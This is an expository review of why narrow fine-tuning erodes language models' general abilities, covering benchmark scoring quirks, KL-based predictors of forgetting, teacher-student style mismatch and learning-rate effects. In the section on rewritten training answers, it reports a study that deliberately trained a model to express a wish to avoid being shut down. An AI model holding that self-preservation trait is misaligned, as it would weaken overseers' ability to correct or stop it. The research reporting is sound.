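Fine-tuning can change how much a model depends on its template, so if a developer trains with one template and tests with another, part of the measured loss may come from the mismatch. A similar problem can arise when the training data mixes examples with and without reasoning. De la Fuente and Conmy trained on such a mix and warn against using one "thinking" setting for all the examples. With a single setting, the examples without reasoning get an empty thinking block, the model learns to produce it, and both GPQA accuracy and the behaviour they wanted to teach get worse. They avoided this by choosing the setting separately for each example.

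### Strict and flexible scoring

The reference solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs followed by the final answer. Lm-evaluation-harness has two rules for extracting the answer from a model's response. The strict rule accepts only a number in the GSM8K format, while the flexible rule takes the last number in the response.

The gap between strict and flexible scores can be larger than most of the capability losses reported in the literature. *zip2zip++* (2026), a study of text compression in language models, reports that the ordinary Phi-3.5-mini scored 37 per cent under the strict rule and 75 per cent under the flexible one. Flexible scoring can also produce the lower score. A 14-billion-parameter model in the same study scored 66 per cent under the strict rule but 49 per cent under the flexible one, because in 275 of 1,319 responses it gave the right answer and then continued with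 an unrelated new problem, from which the flexible rule extracted a number.

When the original model and the modified one fail in different ways, the choice of rule can turn a loss into a gain. This happened in *vSkipper* (2026), which studies models that skip some of their layers to save computation. The modified model scored 5.5 points lower than its base model on GSM8K under the flexible rule and 5.3 points higher under the strict one. The modified model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and the flexible rule extracted 95 as the result. A fifth of the base model's responses gave the answer in a format that the strict rule rejects, for example with a dollar sign before the number.

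Both studies compromised by using the strict reading where there was one and the last number otherwise. In *zip2zip++*, this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 49 to 70 per cent and changed no other result by more than half a point.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can easily produce such mismatches because it changes how answers end. But flexible scoring does not always recover the lost points. In Mai's small experiment, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 3.1 per cent on GSM8K under the strict rule and 3.7 per cent under the flexible one, so the format of the final number explains almost none of its apparent drop from 33.5 per cent. The model may still have learned to skip the working from the short general-purpose answers it was trained on, and no rule for reading the final number can correct for that.

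### The parse rate and its limits

If unreadable answers count as wrong, a test score is the product of two numbers:

strict accuracy = parse rate × accuracy on parsed answers

The parse rate is often low even for models without further fine-tuning. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to find a three-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's answer on 5 per cent of questions in the easier ARC set, 32 per cent in GPQA and 47 per cent in MMLU-Pro. Any training that teaches such a model to state its answer clearly could raise its score considerably. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which compares models' normal answers with compressed ones, found apparent gains of this type. One Gemma model's parse rate on science questions rose from 49 to 88 per cent when its answers were shorter. The study therefore does not report accuracy gains where the parse rate for normal answers was below 95 per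 cent.

De la Fuente and Conmy applied the decomposition to a real loss. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers by another model, as part of a study of alignment training. On GPQA Diamond the original model had an accuracy of about 0.70 and a parse rate of about 0.98. The fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.505 and a parse rate of about 0.71. Dividing accuracy by parse rate gives:

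original model: 0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71

fine-tuned model: 0.505 / 0.71 ≈ 0.71

Unfinished responses do not explain the entire loss of almost 20 points. The fine-tuned model scores about the same as the original on the questions each one answered, but the two models did not answer the same questions. The original model answered nearly all of them, while the fine-tuned model answered about 141 of the 198. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the questions it left unfinished were harder for the original model too. The fine-tuned model was therefore scored on an easier selection, and it should have scored higher than the original if it were as good as before.

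The fair comparison is on the questions that the fine-tuned model finished, and it still did worse than the original model on those. Some made-up numbers show how the loss might divide. The original model got about 139 questions right and the fine-tuned model 100. Suppose the original model got 29 of the 57 unfinished questions right, or about half. It would then have got 110 of the other 141 right, or 78 per cent, against 71 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Of the 39 lost questions, 29 would come from missing answers and 10 from wrong ones.

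The same caution applies to the last column of the table on reasoning traces, since a model may keep its traces mainly on easier questions. This can make little difference for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The fine-tuned model scored 98.4 per cent on the questions where it kept its trace, so the original model could have scored at most 1.6 points higher on them. Selection distorts the comparison much more on a test like GPQA, where the original model gets many questions wrong.

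De la Fuente and Conmy also tested whether the fine-tuned model had failed to answer only because of the limit of 20,000 tokens per response. For each response, they found where the model first committed to an answer, then calculated what the accuracy would have been with a lower limit. The original model kept improving as the limit rose. The fine-tuned model's accuracy levelled off long before 20,000 tokens, because when it did answer, it answered quickly. A higher limit would therefore be unlikely to recover the missing answers. A much lower limit would have understated the original model's accuracy by cutting it off in the middle of its normal reasoning.

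A better scoring program can recover a number written without its hash signs, but it can't recover these missing answers, because the responses never reach a conclusion that even a person could find. Both problems lower the parse rate, and a researcher has to read a sample of the unparsed responses to tell them apart. More lenient scoring can introduce errors here, because it may count a stray option letter in unfinished reasoning as an answer. For this reason, de la Fuente and Conmy kept a strict rule and reported the missing answers separately.

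## Why can training on someone else's answers do damage?

The fine-tuned model that left more than a quarter of its GPQA questions unfinished had been trained on about 10,000 answers from a different model. Several research groups blame losses like this on a mismatch between the training answers and what the model would have written itself. Some argue that training on answers the model would rarely give moves it far from its original behaviour and damages other abilities in the process. Others argue that the model learns another writer's way of reasoning but uses it badly. Both explanations could be true, but they predict different things about which data is safe.

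### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of distance between two models is the KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the possible answers y to a prompt, it is:

KL(p to q) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero if the distributions are identical. The order matters, because the first distribution sets how much each answer counts.

Suppose the original model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.6, another correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.3 of the time. One way to make it always right is to drop the wrong answers and keep A and B in their original proportion. Their probabilities rise to 0.86 and 0.14, each 1/0.7 times the old value, so:

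KL(new to old) = ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36

Another way is to imitate a teacher who always answers B:

KL(new to old) = ln(1/0.1) = ln(10) ≈ 2.30

Both trained models score 100 per cent on this question, but the imitator has moved more than six times as far. Any model that is always right must move at least −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36, because it has to give up the wrong answers. Any further movement equals its divergence from the proportional solution, which is ln 7 ≈ 1.95 for the imitator. Training on a teacher who always answers A would move the model only ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 in total, so fixed answers need not move a model far if they are the ones it was already most likely to give.

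RL tends towards the proportional solution because the model samples A six times as often as B, so training reinforces A more often. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, with a reward of one for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, a standard form of RL converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL(new to old). The proof needs idealised conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet.

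### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether staying close to the original model protects old abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with both RL and SFT, trying dozens of settings for each. For RL they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that do better than the group's average. For SFT, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on six tests of old abilities, including MMLU, IFEval and programming, barely changed under RL but fell under SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with substantial losses on those tests.

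To find out what predicts the loss, researchers built a toy version of the problem that they could train hundreds of times. A small network learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and to recognise items of clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many different answer distributions were equally correct. The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

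The best predictor of forgetting was KL(old to new), averaged over inputs from the new task. A quadratic curve based on it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. KL(new to old) accounted for 93 per cent, and measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent. For the language models, KL(old to new) accounted for 71 per cent. A developer can compute it during training without any data from the old tasks.

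The best predictor, KL(old to new), is therefore the reverse of the divergence in the proof. In the worked example, it would be infinite for both trained models, because they never give wrong answers that the original sometimes gave. Real models never reach a probability of exactly zero. If both trained models keep 1 per cent for wrong answers, and the imitator also keeps 1 per cent for A, the divergence is 3.25 for the imitator and 0.78 for the other model, so the two models rank in the same order in either direction.

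In a more direct test on the toy network, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each image, the distribution over correct labels closest to the network's original output, then used SFT to train on labels drawn from it. This network forgot less than the one they trained with RL. SFT on the output of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL itself. In this setting, then, the damage depends on which answers SFT teaches rather than on SFT as a method.

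### On-policy data or learning from mistakes?

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could each explain the result. The model trains on answers it has just written, and it also learns from wrong answers, because training makes them less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
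|---|---|---|
| The model, during training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just sampled. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO did about as much damage as SFT. The damage therefore depended largely on whether the data was on-policy and little on whether the method learned from wrong answers.

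However, the fixed answers in this comparison all came from other models. The experiment changed both when the answers were sampled and which model wrote them, so it cannot show which of the two matters.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, come closer to separating them. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each training set had 10,000 to 13,000 examples. The answers came from the larger Llama-3.3-70B in ordinary SFT, and from the model itself before training in "Self-SFT". They kept only correct answers in both cases.

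The table compares ordinary SFT with GRPO for the two larger models. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task in percentage points, and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, which included MATH and two safety tests. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
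| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of these drops are probably format shifts. Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's chat answers to GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6 per cent of these comparisons before training, 42.0 per cent after RL on Countdown and none after SFT on Countdown. A model that loses every comparison has more likely stopped writing conversational answers than lost all the knowledge it used in them.

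Self-SFT also caused large losses, even though the model had written every answer. The smallest Qwen model dropped by 3.0 points after training on instruction following, 14.0 after MMLU and 19.5 after Countdown. On MMLU, training on its own answers did slightly more damage than training on those of Llama-3.3-70B. The losses mostly disappeared when Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each epoch. Those models matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with mild forgetting or none.

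These results suggest that once training has changed the model, its earlier answers no longer reflect what it would write now. The learning rate also matters. With a lower rate, Self-SFT forgot less but also learned less, and careful tuning may close much of the gap between SFT and on-policy methods.

Chen and colleagues also found that removing GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model changed little, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers as GRPO does, mostly learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot about as little.

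### Why fresh answers might protect old ones

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and RL by picturing probability as bumps on a line, one for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT minimises KL(target to model) and RL minimises KL(model to target), where the target is the ideal distribution of answers. (RL's Razor instead measures the distance from the original model.) KL(target to model) becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer in the target, so SFT spreads probability across the whole target. KL(model to target) counts only the answers the model gives, so RL can cover just part of the target.

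On this view, RL should forget more than SFT, because nothing forces it to keep covering its old answers. It did in a simulation where the model had only one bump. By the time the model covered 90 per cent of the new bump, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 64 percentage points under SFT and 70 under RL.

The result reversed when the model started with two bumps, one on the old knowledge and one some distance from the new target. SFT lost 12 points of overlap with the old bump, while RL lost almost none. SFT's samples all came from the new target, where the model had very little probability. Training first stretched the nearer bump towards those samples, then took probability from the old bump to cover them. RL's samples came from the model's own two bumps, so training could move the nearer bump to the target and leave the old one in place. RL also began to lose overlap with the old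 bump when the new target was further away.

A language model can answer in many different ways, so the second simulation is the better analogy. It is still only an analogy, because a model's abilities share weights, unlike two bumps on a line.

### Where the distance rule fails

Chen and colleagues also tested the prediction from RL's Razor on their two smallest models. Across all methods and tasks, KL(old to new) had a correlation of 0.52 with the drop on other tasks. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between RL, where both were small, and SFT, where both were large. The relationship was weak among the SFT runs alone. For example, when the smallest Qwen model trained on MMLU, KL was three times as large with Llama-3.3-70B's answers as with the model's own (9.2 against 3.0), but the drop was smaller (11.9 points against 14.0).

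KL predicted forgetting even less reliably in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), which trained chat models on news-style passages with invented facts or on biomedical documents. The correlations between KL and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation comes from a small sample, and training on documents is closer to pretraining than to SFT on answers.

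Having each model rewrite the documents in its own words before training did not reliably help. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 per cent after training on the original news passages, and to 49.9 per cent after training on its own versions. Evidently, text a model writes itself can still be far from its normal output. A rephrased news report contains claims the model would not have made on its own, and it is still a report rather than a reply to a user.

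Padmanabhan and colleagues offer a different account of which abilities suffer. They found that the abilities that had improved most from the pretrained model to the chat model also fell most in fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Fine-tuning on documents may therefore push a chat model back towards its pretrained behaviour, which would explain why instruction following, mathematics and programming lost so much while general knowledge did not.

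A large KL divergence is thus a warning sign, but not a measure of how large the loss will be. It is also unclear why changing a model's outputs on one task should disturb its performance on another. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of this, though *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for one in individual attention heads.

### Training on another model's chat replies

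The researchers who ran the pirate experiment studied the damage from off-model data in more detail. They used LoRA to train one model, the student, on the replies of another, the teacher, to general chat prompts from the Alpaca set. They then tested each student on 200 questions from each of MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 (a selection from MATH) and a set of Olympiad problems.

Most students kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some became much worse at MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems. The size of the loss varied widely with the pair of models, and scores fell more on harder problems than on easy ones. Removing the few simple mathematics problems from the Alpaca data made no difference. Each test had only 200 questions, so this design can detect only large losses.

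The simplest explanation, that the student imitates a weaker teacher, seems to explain at most part of the damage. The student might infer from the chat replies how capable the teacher is and answer mathematics questions at the same level. Weaker teachers did tend to do more harm, but Qwen students also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicts a substantial loss even when teacher and student are equally good. Most of the link between a teacher's weakness and the student's loss came from the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and also made harmful teachers. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

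The damage does not seem to come simply from the teacher's text being too surprising. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, measures how surprising a text is to a model. The perplexity of the replies was only weakly related to the damage they did. Training students on teacher-generated lists of three-digit numbers also did much less damage than training them on the chat replies, even though the lists had a higher perplexity.

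This result may look like a problem for RL's Razor, but surprise and distance are different things. The average loss on a teacher's text is the sum of two parts:

average loss = randomness of the teacher's text + KL(teacher to student)

Training can reduce only the KL part of the loss. If the teacher samples uniformly from the 900 three-digit numbers and the student assigns them the same probabilities, the student's loss on each number is ln(900) ≈ 6.8, but the KL part is zero and the student has nothing to learn. The number lists are therefore evidence against perplexity as the cause, but distance remains a possible cause.

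The researchers also tested whether training on another model's answers just adds noise to the weights. They trained students on a mix of replies written by the student and the teacher, with a label in the system prompt showing which model had written each one. At test time, mathematics scores fell only under the teacher's label, whereas noise would have lowered them under both. When they repeated the test with full fine-tuning, the Qwen students behaved the same way, but Llama-3.3-70B got worse under both labels.

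### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers attribute the damage to the student adopting a reasoning style that it has never learned to use well. Style here includes typical phrases, the order and size of steps, notation and the way the model checks its work. For example, Qwen models normally write mathematics in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and often use it even in chat replies. After training on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, they stopped using LaTeX. RL had taught them to solve problems in their own style but had given them no comparable practice in Llama's.

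Several results fit this explanation. Training on the number lists, which contain no reasoning to imitate, did little harm. Two Qwen3 models that can reason before answering lost less capability when the researchers trained them on off-model replies without reasoning and turned reasoning on for the test. A student's score also improved when the researchers either started its answer with some text from the student's original version or briefly trained it on its own earlier replies.

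The researchers also tried to keep the student from absorbing the teacher's style. During training, they put ten of the teacher's replies in the system prompt, so that the prompt would lead the student to write in that style. They removed these replies before testing the student. This reduced the capability loss for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but helped Llama-3.3-70B and the smallest Qwen model less. Using ten replies from a model other than the teacher never helped.

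The pirate experiment is harder to explain this way. Talking like a pirate is an unfamiliar style, but training on it hardly affected the scores outside instruction following. The explanation holds only if style means how a model organises its reasoning and not how it sounds. A Qwen model that talks like a pirate may still break a problem into the same steps. This distinction is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not measure the two aspects of style separately.

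The most direct evidence comes from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*. They trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, for nine epochs on 80,000 answers to programming questions, a larger run than small-scale SFT, and varied which model wrote each part of the answers. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, which is better at programming. In their own method, TESSY, the two models take turns within a single answer. The teacher writes the substance, such as code and solution steps, and the student writes the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", and the final answer. The table shows scores in per cent on a programming test, LiveCodeBench v5, and on GPQA Diamond.

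| Training answers | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Student's best of five attempts | 54.6 | 60.6 |
| Student's, with the teacher's answer as a guide | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 60.4 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 47.9 | 54.3 |
| Teacher's reasoning and final answer | 41.3 | 55.8 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 59.3 |

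Training on answers from a teacher model that was better at programming made the student worse at programming. TESSY improved the student's programming by almost 8 points, even though the teacher wrote up to 78 per cent of the tokens. In science, the student lost about 4 to 6 points when the teacher wrote all of the reasoning, and almost nothing when the teacher wrote only the final answer. This is consistent with an unfamiliar reasoning style causing the damage.

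The programming scores are less clear. The lowest came from training on answers in which only the final part was the teacher's, so some of that loss may reflect a change in how the student formats its code. TESSY's answers were also better than the teacher's own. With reasoning limited to 40,000 tokens, they solved 11 percentage points more problems on another programming test than the teacher did alone, partly because the student's phrasing led the teacher to finish sooner.

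A larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved slightly after training on the teacher's answers, so a mismatch does not always cause a loss. But developers have also met the problem outside such experiments. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a teacher's synthetic reasoning that conflicted with how the developers' own model reasoned, and concludes that correct reasoning is not enough if its structure does not suit the student.

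Huang and colleagues found that nine epochs of training on the student's own best attempts did almost no harm, but Chen and colleagues found that two epochs of Self-SFT did a great deal. The studies used different models, tasks and learning rates, and any of these could explain the different results. Training on self-written answers is safer on average, but it can still do damage.

### The same content from different writers

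A teacher's answers differ from a student's in content as well as style. A stronger model may include different facts or give different advice, and this could cause the harm. To rule this out, De la Fuente and Conmy held the content roughly fixed. They had GPT-4.1 write answers that showed one of the two traits they wanted to teach, concern for animal welfare or a wish to avoid being shut down. Different models then rewrote the same answers to bring out the reasons behind the trait, and the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version, with three random seeds per trait.

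| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.73–0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the student itself | 0.67–0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model of the same family | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.57–0.60 |

The student lost 12 to 17 points when trained on rewrites from a different model family, and 3 to 7 points when trained on its own rewrites or those of a larger Qwen model from its own family. The larger model's rewrites did about as little damage as the student's own, so who wrote the text matters less than how close it is to what the student would write. The student also kept more of its GPQA score when it assigned the rewrites a higher probability, as measured by its loss on them.

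This agrees with the distance explanation but seems to conflict with the weak effect of perplexity in the chat experiments. However, the rewrites all had similar content, so differences in their perplexity probably came mostly from the writer rather than from the randomness of the text. De la Fuente and Conmy point out that the writers also differ in ways other than distance, so the comparison cannot prove that distance is the cause.

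The effect was also limited to GPQA. On 400 MMLU questions, training on the student's rewrites and training on GPT-4.1's produced no clear difference in scores. On 400 MATH questions, both lowered the score by similar amounts. The MATH result is surprising because math scores fell most in the chat experiments. It suggests that the damage depends on the kind of text as well as on its writer.

Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites also gave the student both traits more strongly than training on its own rewrites did. Text that differs more from what the student would write leaves it more to learn, so the stronger traits and the larger capability loss may both result from the student changing more. A fair test would compare the writers at equal trait strength, for example by training longer on the student's own rewrites until the trait is as strong as with GPT-4.1's.

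## How much depends on the learning rate and other settings?

The gap between SFT and on-policy training in *Retaining by Doing* depends heavily on the settings for SFT. Joshi and colleagues reran the paper's most damaging case, in which Llama-3.1-8B trains on MMLU questions. With settings close to the original ones, the model gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33 on other tasks. With a learning rate one-fifth as high and batches one-eighth as large, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the other tasks.

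### Why the size of a weight change matters

Suppose a model's weights are at a minimum of its loss on old tasks. If fine-tuning changes them by d, a list with one number per weight, the old loss rises by approximately:

increase in old loss ≈ ½ dᵀHd

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so the formula includes only the curvature. The change in the weights, d, appears twice in the formula, so halving every weight's change cuts the damage to a quarter.

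In a model with two weights, the old loss might have a curvature of 8 along the first weight and 2 along the second. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a and b, the old loss rises by ½(8a² + 2b²). Changing both weights by 1 raises the old loss by 5, while changing both by 0.5 raises it by 1.25.

The smaller change may barely reduce performance on the new task. Suppose the task is a single question with two possible answers. The model initially scores the right answer 2 below the wrong one, and each unit of change in either weight raises the right answer's score by 4. The full change gives the right answer a lead of 6 and a probability of 0.998, while half the change gives it a lead of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The model picks the right answer in both cases, so its accuracy is the same.

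The loss on the old task also depends on the direction of the change. Changing only the first weight by 1 raises that loss by 4, while changing only the second by the same amount raises it by 1, even though both changes improve performance on the new task equally.

The formula becomes less accurate as the change grows, because it leaves out every term beyond the curvature term. A chat model is also unlikely to be at an exact minimum of the loss on any particular old task. If the loss has a slope there, part of the damage is proportional to d, so halving d only halves that part. A benchmark score can also hold steady while the loss rises, then fall quickly once wrong answers become more likely than correct ones on many questions.

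The argument explains why a model that changes less forgets less, but not why a low learning rate should help if the model trains until it has learned as much as it would at a high one. If the new task required the full change in both weights, small steps would end at the same point as large ones and do the same damage.

### Why small steps might do less damage for the same learning

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models, each with about a billion weights, on replies from a set of conversations by Anthropic. They used a range of learning rates and compared models that had learned the data equally well, as measured by training loss. Models trained at higher learning rates did worse on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. Their internal activity had also drifted further from the original model's,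 as measured by the angle between the main directions of activity before and after training.

To explain this, Rofin and colleagues examined a single training step. As the step gets longer, the drift grows roughly in proportion, but the loss falls by less and less. Suppose a full step lowers the loss by 1 and causes 1 unit of drift, while a half step lowers the loss by 0.75 and causes 0.5 units of drift. The half step then causes only 0.67 units of drift per unit of progress, compared with 1 for the full step. Over many steps, a model with a high learning rate drifts further to reach the same loss, if the drift accumulates rather than cancels out.

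How large a step is too large depends on the model's sharpness, the highest curvature of its loss in any direction. In plain gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction by 1 − (learning rate × curvature). With a curvature of 8, a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the distance to a fifth, while a rate of 0.3 multiplies it by −1.4, so the step overshoots the minimum and ends further away. The distance grows whenever the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.25 here, so a sharper model has a lower limit.

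Rofin and colleagues argue that models become sharper late in pretraining because developers lower the learning rate then. In SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, sharpness stayed flat until its developers began to lower the rate, then rose steeply. Copies saved after that point also forgot more when fine-tuned. This would make finished models especially easy to damage through fine-tuning.

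However, the link between the falling learning rate and sharpness is only a correlation. When Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the rate, sharpness did not rise in either run. They suspect that the runs were too short or that using different training text affected the result. Their fine-tuning experiments also started from pretrained models rather than chat models. They measured losses with multiple-choice tests, which tend to show smaller losses than free-form ones.

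Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, derive an upper bound on the damage for a fixed amount of learning:

increase in general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Δ is the improvement on the new data, λ is the size of each update, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. If Δ, k₁ and k₂ are all 1, the bound is 1.5 for updates of size 0.5 and 1.1 for updates of size 0.1. It never falls below 1, however small the updates, so the theorem does not guarantee learning without loss. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual damage could be much smaller and need not decrease as λ does.

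The proof replaces SFT with a simpler process. At each update, the new probability of a token is proportional to its old probability to the power 1 − λ times its target probability to the power λ. If there are only two possible tokens, one with a probability of 0.1 and a target of 0.9 moves to 0.5 when λ is 0.5 and to about 0.15 when λ is 0.1. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this process is not strictly equivalent to SFT. They also assume that only a few tokens need a large change, and that the model can change those while barely changing the rest. The second assumption limits the side effects that a theory of capability loss has to explain.

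A second theorem concerns hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. The largest safe update is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hard tokens per example, so the limit is half as large for an answer with four times as many hard tokens. Training on a bare label should therefore be safe at a higher learning rate than training on a long explanation.

The feature-interference theory of Hang Chen and colleagues starts from the data rather than the step size. They assume that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its internal activity, and that it has far more features than dimensions. The directions therefore cannot all be at right angles. When the model reads the strength of feature i, it also picks up some of every other active feature:

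reading of feature i = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(fᵢ · fⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the true strength of the feature, and the sum over all other features j is interference. The dot product fᵢ · fⱼ measures the overlap between two directions, which is zero when they are at right angles and one when they are identical.

Pretraining text is so varied that any two features are rarely active together. If each is independently active 1 per cent of the time, both are active only 0.01 per cent of the time. The model can then keep the overlap between their directions small. Narrow training data repeatedly activates the same few features together, and Hang Chen and colleagues argue that this makes their directions merge. If the overlap between two features grows from 0.05 to 0.6, then on general text where only one is active, at a strength of 1, the reading of the absent feature also rises from 0.05 to 0.6. This can be enough to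 make the model rank a wrong token above the right one if the right token's lead was small.

This account is compatible with the curvature argument, since a smaller weight change should also merge features less. But it relies on a strong idealisation, a virtual set of weights in which each row corresponds to exactly one feature, whereas real weights each serve several. Hang Chen and colleagues also propose a training loss, AEGIS, that limits how far the model's internal activity shifts towards any competing token. On 14 tasks, AEGIS beat representative existing methods at both learning and retention, using about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary SFT.

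### Lower learning rates in practice

Lin and colleagues tested learning rates on two specialised tasks that open models do badly. MedCalc has about 10,000 training examples of medical calculations from patient notes, with worked reasoning. In ESCI, the model judges how well a product matches a shopping query, and the training set has either 49,000 examples with only a label or 34,000 with reasoning. They trained each model for up to 20 epochs and kept the version that did best on the new task.

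The table shows MedCalc results in per cent for ordinary SFT at two learning rates. General ability is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and a programming test, except for Gemma, where it excludes the programming test.

| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
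| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower on the new task and 31 points higher on general ability than at the higher rate. The largest drop on the new task was 5 points, for Qwen2.5-3B on MedCalc, and a developer who needs those points would have to weigh them against the loss of general ability. The higher rate did less damage to scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, consistent with the other evidence that such tests are less sensitive.

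The results on ESCI fit the theorem about hard tokens. When the training answers contained only a label, the models lost about as little capability at the higher learning rate as at the lower one. This may also partly explain why the cyberattack classifier, which learned from one token per example, lost no capability after 42,000 examples.

In some of the experiments, general ability still fell noticeably at a low learning rate, or the new task suffered. The rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues trained a programming model on 395,000 mathematics examples, a rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance, while 0.0000005 held back learning. Low rates can also require more training. Gemma3-4B reached its best MedCalc score at the lower rate only around the twelfth epoch.

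There is no single safe learning rate. The rate that did so much damage on MedCalc, 0.000005, is the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried, and their best-balanced settings used rates four to ten times as high. One likely reason is that the MedCalc run was much longer. At a batch size of 16, its twenty epochs come to about 12,600 steps, compared with about 334 in Joshi and colleagues' chemistry run.

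### Tuning for retention as well as gain

Joshi and colleagues ran the most systematic test of settings for small-scale SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on each of the chemistry, tool-use and bar-examination sets, using every combination of seven learning rates and three batch sizes (21 per task). They measured retention as the average score on the nine older abilities described earlier, testing four with multiple-choice questions and five with free-form ones.

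In one pair of tool-use runs, gentler settings preserved more of the older abilities and gave up little improvement on the new task. The harsher run, described earlier, used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, and lost 33 points on IFEval. The gentler run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. It gained 1.03 points less on the new task, or about one question out of 97, but it retained 9.27 points more on the average of six older abilities and lost only 3.4 points on IFEval. The two runs differ in both settings, so they do not isolate the effect of the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues ran these tests without a chat template, so part of the loss could come from a greater dependence on the template.

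A developer who looks only at the new task would pick the harsher run. Joshi and colleagues therefore compare three rules for choosing settings:

- New task only: choose the settings with the largest learning delta.
- Joint: choose the largest sum of the learning delta and the retention delta, so that a point lost on average cancels a point gained.
- Budget: choose the largest learning delta among settings that lose no more than a fixed amount, such as two points.

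For chemistry, the joint rule selected an SFT run that gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. The new-task rule selected one that gained 2.2 points more but lost 7.1 more. The joint rule weights gains and losses equally, which is a value judgement. A company that needs a specialised classifier may care little about programming, while a safety researcher may not want to give up any general ability for a stronger trained behaviour.

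The table compares SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that is given the correct answer. The first two columns of numbers use the joint rule, and the last two show the largest gain within a budget. All figures are in percentage points.

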